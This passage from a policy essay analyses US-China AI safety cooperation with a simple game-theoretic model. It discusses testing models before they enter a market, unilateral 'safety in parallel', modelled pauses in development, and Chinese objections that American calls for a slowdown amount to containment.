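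Market access could give China a further reason to match. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (August 2026) proposes testing all capable models, American and Chinese, for safety and allowing only those that pass into the American market. This kind of pressure works in the game because a Chinese company could escape the penalty by making its model safer. China already makes foreign developers pass its own checks before they serve the Chinese public, so it would have little basis for objecting to the principle. However, people in other countries could still download a model that failed, and Beijing might see testing by an American body as a trade barrier. Just Security suggests that a neutral international agency might eventually do the testing.

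### Western safety work whatever China does

Sheehan (2026) thinks binding agreements between the United States and China are probably out of reach for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own security, regardless of what the other does. The two would still exchange testing methods and explain their safeguards to each other. He writes that the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

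Paying for safety alone gives the worst result in the simple game because the game assumes that one side skipping safety work is enough to cause the whole loss. Suppose instead that each side that skips it causes half the loss. At L = 3, a measure that costs 0.4 and gives a rival that skips it an advantage of 0.6 is then worth taking whatever the rival does, provided it prevents the accidents that side would otherwise cause. With the original safety cost of 2 and a gain of 5 for getting ahead, L would have to exceed 14 for paying alone to be worthwhile. Unilateral work therefore makes good sense for testing, monitoring and security, but is much harder to justify for long delays.

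In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by the leading country alone reduces the chance of catastrophe almost as much as a pause by both countries. The chance is 80% if both race, 27% if both pause, and 29% if only the leader pauses. The leader could not pause for longer without being overtaken. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to reach a certain level of AI ends the danger everywhere. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe with a two-year joint pause is 79% rather than 7%.

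Sheehan would not trade chips for Chinese safety work, arguing that a country that treats safety as a half-hearted concession will do it badly. This objection is strong for research and training oversight, which are hard to inspect and depend on the skill and motivation of the people doing them. It is weaker for a promise to withhold model weights, because outsiders can see whether a company has kept that promise. Refusing any trade also leaves the United States with fewer ways to reward China for expensive measures it would not take on its own.

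### The Chinese argument about containment

Chinese critics say that American calls for a slowdown are meant to keep China behind. In September 2026 Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Two months later, Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks. His prediction was therefore too sweeping, but such a short delay does little to refute his view of the motives.

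His argument does expose a weakness in the game, which assumes that each side loses only 2 when both pay. An agreement that freezes capabilities also preserves the American lead. If Beijing counts its lost chance to catch up as a further loss of 4, it gets −6 when both pay. At L = 3 it would prefer a race, which gives it −3, so even perfect verification could not produce an agreement. At L = 10 it would still skip if the United States paid, because skipping gives it −5, and it would match only once L passed 11. China could therefore refuse a slowdown even if it took the danger seriously.

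An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring every new model to pass certain tests instead of capping all progress, so that China could keep catching up. Amodei's September essay made the problem worse by combining its proposed slowdown with requests for tighter chip controls and limits on China's use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

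The timing of the Chinese reaction suggests that those requests mattered. American AI leaders had made similar calls in June and July 2026, and Sheehan and Zhuang found some coverage of these statements in Chinese media but no official response. The official attacks began only after Amodei's essay. But his essay was more prominent and detailed than the earlier statements, which could also explain the reaction. An American proposal for a slowdown that asked for no new restrictions on China would better test whether Beijing objects to slowing down or to staying behind.
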